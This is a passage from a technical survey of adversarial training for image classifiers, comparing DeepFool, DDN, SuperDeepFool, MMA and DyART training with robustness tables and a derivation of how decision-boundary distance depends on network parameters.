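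Fine-tuning on DeepFool's perturbations raised that distance by 50% on the MNIST networks and by about 40% on the Network in Network for CIFAR-10. Much of the gain appeared after one epoch. Fine-tuning with the fast gradient sign method sometimes lowered the distance, and it also reduced accuracy on clean images. The table gives the test error after each kind of fine-tuning.

| Network | Original images | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign |
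|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the fast gradient sign perturbations were too long. To check, they fine-tuned networks with DeepFool's perturbations multiplied by 2 and by 3, and the resulting networks were less robust. A long enough perturbation can make a handwritten 1 look like a 7 while its training label is still 1.

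The gains of 40% and 50% are weak evidence of robustness, because DeepFool both produced the training examples and measured the result. The distance DeepFool measures can grow because the network's boundary has moved away from the data, or because the boundary has bent so that DeepFool's greedy steps take a longer route to it. DeepFool can't distinguish the two. The same paper documents this problem with the fast gradient sign method. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used that method both to fine-tune the Network in Network and to measure its robustness, it exaggerated the effect of training and missed a loss of robustness after the first epoch that DeepFool detected.

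### Training with DDN and SuperDeepFool

Rony and colleagues trained networks on the output of DDN in 2018 and evaluated them more carefully. At each training step, they ran DDN for 100 iterations on every image and shortened any perturbation whose L2 length exceeded 2.4 on MNIST or 1 on CIFAR-10. To save time on CIFAR-10, they first trained a WRN-28-10 on clean images for 200 epochs, then trained it on DDN examples for only 30 more.

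For comparison, they downloaded networks that the developers of projected-gradient training published. They attacked every network with the full Carlini–Wagner search, DeepFool and 1,000 iterations of DDN, and kept the smallest perturbation for each image.

| Dataset | Training | Median L2 distance | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 1.39 | 40.8% at radius 1.5 |
| MNIST | projected gradient | 1.83 | 67.3% at radius 1.5 |
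| MNIST | DDN | 2.55 | 87.2% at radius 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0.12 | 0.1% at radius 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | projected gradient | 0.58 | 56.1% at radius 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 0.82 | 67.6% at radius 0.5 |

The networks trained with DDN were also slightly more accurate than the published networks on clean images, at 99.0% against 98.5% on MNIST and 89.0% against 87.3% on CIFAR-10. Part of the lead probably comes from the choice of norm, since the published networks were most likely trained against L∞ attacks.

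Evaluating with DeepFool alone would have reversed the MNIST result, making the network trained with projected gradient descent look more robust than the one trained with DDN. DeepFool's median distance was 5.29 on the former and 4.18 on the latter.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found 67.5% accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5, almost exactly the 67.6% claimed in the original paper.

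They used this network as the baseline for training with SuperDeepFool. Their own WRN-28-10 trained on clean images for 200 epochs and then on SuperDeepFool's adversarial examples for 60, with at most six iterations per attack and perturbation size capped at 2.6. The cap matters little because the finished network's median distance is about 1, so for nearly every image, training used whatever adversarial example the attack found. The next table gives accuracy under the L2 version of AutoAttack.

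| Radius | DDN training | SuperDeepFool training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| 0.3 | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| 0.4 | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| 0.5 | 67.5% | 68.1% |
| 0.6 | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The SuperDeepFool network is ahead at every radius, though by only 0.6 points at 0.5. Its accuracy falls by 11.6 points between 0.4 and 0.5, but by only 3.4 points in the interval before and 4.2 in the one after, which suggests that one of the values may be wrong. Under the L∞ version of AutoAttack at 8/255, the SuperDeepFool network kept 38.1% accuracy and the DDN network 29.6%, although both were trained only on L2 perturbations.

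The difference between the two networks is larger under minimum-norm attacks. SuperDeepFool's median distance was 1.01 on the network trained with SuperDeepFool and 0.73 on the one trained with DDN, and DDN, FAB and ALMA gave similar gaps. SuperDeepFool still found the shortest perturbations on the network trained against it, so that network had not just learned to resist SuperDeepFool. FMN gave a median of 1.43 on both networks, so an evaluation with FMN alone would have shown no gain. On the DDN-trained network, that median is about twice what the other attacks found.

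These results don't isolate the effect of the attack, because the two training runs also differed in their caps and in the number of adversarial epochs. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues didn't train their own network with projected gradient descent, but relied on the earlier finding that DDN training beat it.

### How the distance depends on the parameters

Training on the nearest adversarial example makes intuitive sense, because lowering the logit margin at a boundary point moves the boundary outward there. The size of the movement follows from a short calculation. Let θ stand for the network's parameters, x̂ for the boundary point nearest to the input x, and d for its distance from x. The logit margin f is zero at x̂ before and after a small change Δθ in the parameters. If x̂ moves by Δx̂, then

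∇ₓf · Δx̂ + ∇_θf · Δθ = 0,

with both gradients taken at x̂. Under L2, the distance changes by the part of Δx̂ that points along the perturbation. At the nearest boundary point the perturbation is parallel to ∇ₓf, so this part is ∇ₓf · Δx̂ / ‖∇ₓf‖₂. Substituting the first equation gives

∇_θd = − ∇_θf(x̂) / ‖∇ₓf(x̂)‖₂.

For other norms, the dual norm replaces the L2 norm in the denominator. Because of the minus sign, lowering the logit margin at x̂ increases the distance, and the denominator makes the same reduction move the boundary further where the margin is flatter.

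In the running example, the constant 4 is the logit of the correct class and can serve as the parameter. The derivative of f = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4 with respect to this constant is −1, and the input gradient at (1.111, 0.832) has length 7.01, so the distance should grow by 1/7.01 = 0.143 per unit increase in the constant. Raising the constant from 4 to 4.1 should increase the distance from 0.350 to 0.364, which matches the exact distance to the larger ellipse. Under L∞, the L1 norm of the gradient at the nearest point is 8.72, so the predicted increase for the same change is 0.011, and the exact distance goes from 0.272 to 0.283.

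Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, derived the L2 version from the Lagrangian. Their printed formula omits the minus sign that their optimality condition implies. Without it, raising the logit margin at x̂ would make the network more robust, which contradicts the theorem behind their method. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, gave the version for every Lp norm with p ≥ 1, expressed as the speed at which the boundary moves away from an input during training. Their logit margin has the opposite sign, so their formula needs no minus sign.

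Earlier attempts to increase the distance from inputs to the decision boundary used DeepFool's estimate at the clean input, |f(x)|/‖∇ₓf(x)‖. This estimate is inaccurate, and because it contains the input gradient, differentiating it with respect to the network's weights requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. The exact formula for the distance's gradient uses only first derivatives, but they must be evaluated at the nearest boundary point, which an attack has to find.

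Xu and colleagues point out that the formula also holds at a boundary point that is only locally nearest. In that case it describes the distance to that part of the boundary, and training on the point can shorten the true distance to the boundary. Suppose the input is at (0, 0.1) and the attack returns (0, −1), at distance 1.1. Shifting the whole ellipse down by 0.05 is one way to lower the margin at (0, −1). This increases the distance to the lower boundary point to 1.15, but reduces the distance to the true nearest point from 0.9 to 0.85.

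### What fixed-radius training does to the distance

Ding and colleagues used the same reasoning to analyse ordinary adversarial training. They consider an update that lowers the highest logit margin within radius ε of an input, and distinguish three cases:

- If ε equals the input's distance to the boundary, the distance can't fall.
- If ε is smaller, the update improves a lower bound on the distance.
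- If ε is larger, it improves only an upper bound, and the distance itself may shrink.

The third case can occur on the ellipse, where the distance is 0.350 and ε is 0.5. Suppose an update halves the other class's logit and lowers the correct class's logit from 4 to 1.9, so that f = 0.5·(x₁² + 4x₂²) − 1.9. The boundary shrinks to the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 3.8 and the distance drops to 0.321, even though the update looks like progress because the highest margin in the ball falls from 1.14 to 0.67.

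Such updates happen in real training. Xu and colleagues took two partly trained ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, one with no robustness and one with 42% accuracy under attack. They took one adversarial training step on a batch of images at an L∞ radius of 8/255, located each image's nearest boundary point with FAB, and computed the boundary's speed from the formula. Among the correctly classified images closer to the boundary than 8/255, the boundary moved toward 28.8% of them in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the update used those same images. The measurement covers one batch per network, and FAB guarantees at best a locally nearest point.

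### MMA training

Ding and colleagues' method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, aims to enlarge the distances themselves. Margin here means the distance from an input to the decision boundary, not the logit margin. For each correctly classified input the loss is

max(0, d_max − d),

so training tries to increase the distance d until it reaches the threshold d_max and then leaves the input alone. Misclassified inputs get an ordinary classification loss, since they have no distance to enlarge.

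The method finds a boundary point and lowers a loss there, which changes the distance in the right direction without applying the formula for ∇_θd directly. The logit margin gave unstable gradients, because the wrong class with the largest logit can change from one step to the next. Ding and colleagues therefore replace the largest wrong logit with the logarithm of the sum of exponentials of all the wrong logits. For the photograph with logits 5, 3 and 1, this soft margin is log(e³ + e¹) − 5 = −1.87, compared with −2 for the logit margin. The soft margin is never smaller than the logit margin, so it reaches zero no later, and the distance to the soft boundary is a lower bound on the distance to the real one.

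The gradient of the cross-entropy training loss at that point equals the gradient of the soft margin multiplied by the total probability of the wrong classes. On the soft boundary that probability is one half for every input, so MMA training gives every active input the same weight. The exact gradient of the average distance would divide each input's contribution by the length of its input gradient, so an input whose gradient has length 1 would count seven times as much as one whose gradient has length 7. MMA training increases each input's distance when that input is considered alone, but it doesn't follow the direction that increases the average distance fastest.

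The method stores a distance for every training image and uses it as the radius for projected gradient descent. To find the boundary point, it then bisects along the direction of the resulting perturbation, and it stores the new distance for next time. In the running example with a stored distance of 0.5, projected gradient descent ends at (1.140, 0.980), and the bisection stops at distance 0.350. Ding and colleagues note that another minimum-norm attack, such as DDN, could find the boundary point instead.

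Training only on boundary points made the loss very flat between the clean image and the perturbed one, which weakened the attack used in training. Ding and colleagues therefore gave the clean image a third of the weight and the boundary point two thirds.

The MMA training paper compared L2 MMA training on CIFAR-10 with d_max = 3 against ordinary adversarial training at a fixed radius of 2.5. After every epoch, 1,000 steps of DDN estimated the distances of 500 training images to the decision boundary. By the end of training, 37.8% of the images had distances below 0.05 with fixed-radius training, compared with 20.4% with MMA training. Fixed-radius training also pushed some other images beyond 2.5. These results fit the idea that training does little to increase an image's distance when the radius is larger than that distance.

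The next table shows L∞ results on CIFAR-10. The numbers after each method are the training radius or d_max in units of 1/255. The last column averages accuracy on clean images and at eight radii from 4/255 to 32/255. TRADES is a fixed-radius method with separate loss terms for accuracy and robustness.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
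| Fixed radius 8 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% | 27.3% |
| Fixed radius 16 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% | 28.3% |
| Fixed radius 24 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| Radius rising from 0 to 24 | 58.4% | 49.1% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% | 26.5% |
| MMA 12 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 1.4% | 26.9% |
| MMA 32 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% | 29.4% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 30.5% |

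MMA training is much less sensitive to d_max than fixed-radius adversarial training is to its radius. Nearly tripling d_max lowered clean accuracy by 4 points, while tripling the fixed radius left a network that does little better than guessing among the ten classes. Increasing the radius linearly over 50 epochs recovered most of the lost accuracy. This is expected from the three cases, because early in training almost every distance is smaller than 24/255.

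The advantage in robustness is smaller. MMA 32 beats the network with fixed radius 8 by less than a percentage point at 8/255 and by more at larger radii. TRADES beats MMA 32 at every radius up to 12/255 and on average, but MMA 32 is slightly ahead from 16/255 on.

All of these accuracies come from projected gradient descent. Ding and colleagues ran it from ten random starts on each network and added 310 perturbations transferred from 31 other networks. To check for gradient masking, they also ran a gradient-free attack on the first 100 test images, and it succeeded on none that projected gradient descent had missed. However, when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on MMA 32, its accuracy at 8/255 was 41.4% instead of 47.2%. A network can thus pass a test for gradient masking and still have its robust accuracy overestimated by several points, because the attacks tried on it are too similar.

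### DyART: weighting the closest inputs most

MMA training counts a gain of 0.1 the same for an input at distance 0.1 as for one at 0.5. Xu and colleagues argue that the closest inputs should come first, and their method, dynamics-aware robust training (DyART), minimizes the average of

h(d) = e^(−αd)/α for d below a threshold r₀, and 0 beyond it.

DyART's loss falls as the distance grows, most steeply at small distances. With α = 5, the slope at distance 0.1 is 7.4 times the slope at 0.5. Suppose an update moves two inputs from distances 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.05 and 0.6. The sum of the distances rises, so MMA's objective improves if d_max is 1, but DyART's loss, summed over the two inputs, gets worse, rising from 0.138 to 0.166. The threshold r₀ keeps the network from training on points far from any clean image.

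DyART also uses the exact gradient, including the division by the length of the input gradient that MMA training leaves out. Earlier methods that give more weight to vulnerable inputs used proxies for the distance to the decision boundary, such as the number of attack steps needed to change the label, or the logit margin. The logit margin is a poor proxy because scaling up all the logits increases it without moving the boundary.

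Finding the nearest boundary point with FAB for every image at every training step would take too much computation. DyART therefore replaces the distance with a soft version that is a lower bound, like the one in MMA training. The user can control the gap between this bound and the true distance.

Xu and colleagues report that DyART reduces the number of vulnerable inputs that the decision boundary moves toward, and that it is more robust than leading defenses at various perturbation sizes on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. An objective without a fixed radius should improve robustness over a range of sizes, but this doesn't imply a lead at any particular radius. Given what happened with MMA, the result at a benchmark radius needs confirmation from an attack that DyART's developers did not choose.

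### Why most adversarial training keeps a fixed radius

There is no evidence from published networks that training on nearest adversarial examples works better than fixed-radius training at a benchmark's radius. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran AutoAttack at an L2 radius of 0.5 on several CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The MMA network kept 67.6% accuracy. A fixed-radius network from 2020, whose developers had concentrated on avoiding overfitting, also kept 67.6% and had slightly higher clean accuracy. Two fixed-radius networks from 2021, trained with large numbers of additional real or generated images, kept 82.3% and 76.1%. The gap therefore reflects data more than the choice of attack, but it is far larger than any gain one minimum-norm method has shown over another.

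MMA's 67.6% may be too high. It fell to 63.4% when Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced AutoAttack's targeted APGD with SuperDeepFool. They write that the two attacks break almost the same images, which is hard to reconcile with a four-point gap.

Fixed-radius attacks have a computational advantage in adversarial training. Xu and colleagues used ten steps of projected gradient descent, while DDN training took 100 iterations per image. SuperDeepFool needs few iterations, but each one requires gradients for several classes. With a fixed number of steps, all images in a batch also finish together, whereas the number of SuperDeepFool iterations varies by image.

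A fixed radius is also easier to justify mathematically. The allowed perturbations don't depend on the network's parameters, so under suitable conditions the gradient of the worst-case loss is the gradient of the loss at the worst point. In a minimum-norm problem the constraint does depend on the parameters, so the correct gradient has the extra factor 1/‖∇ₓf‖. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that DDN training lacks the theoretical guarantees of the fixed-radius method, but add that the fixed-radius method also relies on approximate attacks in practice.

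Finally, training at a fixed radius matches how the field evaluates robustness. RobustBench measures L2 robustness at radius 0.5, so a network's score does not improve when an image's distance from the decision boundary increases from 0.6 to 0.9 or from 0.05 to 0.3. MMA training and DyART are good at the second kind of improvement.
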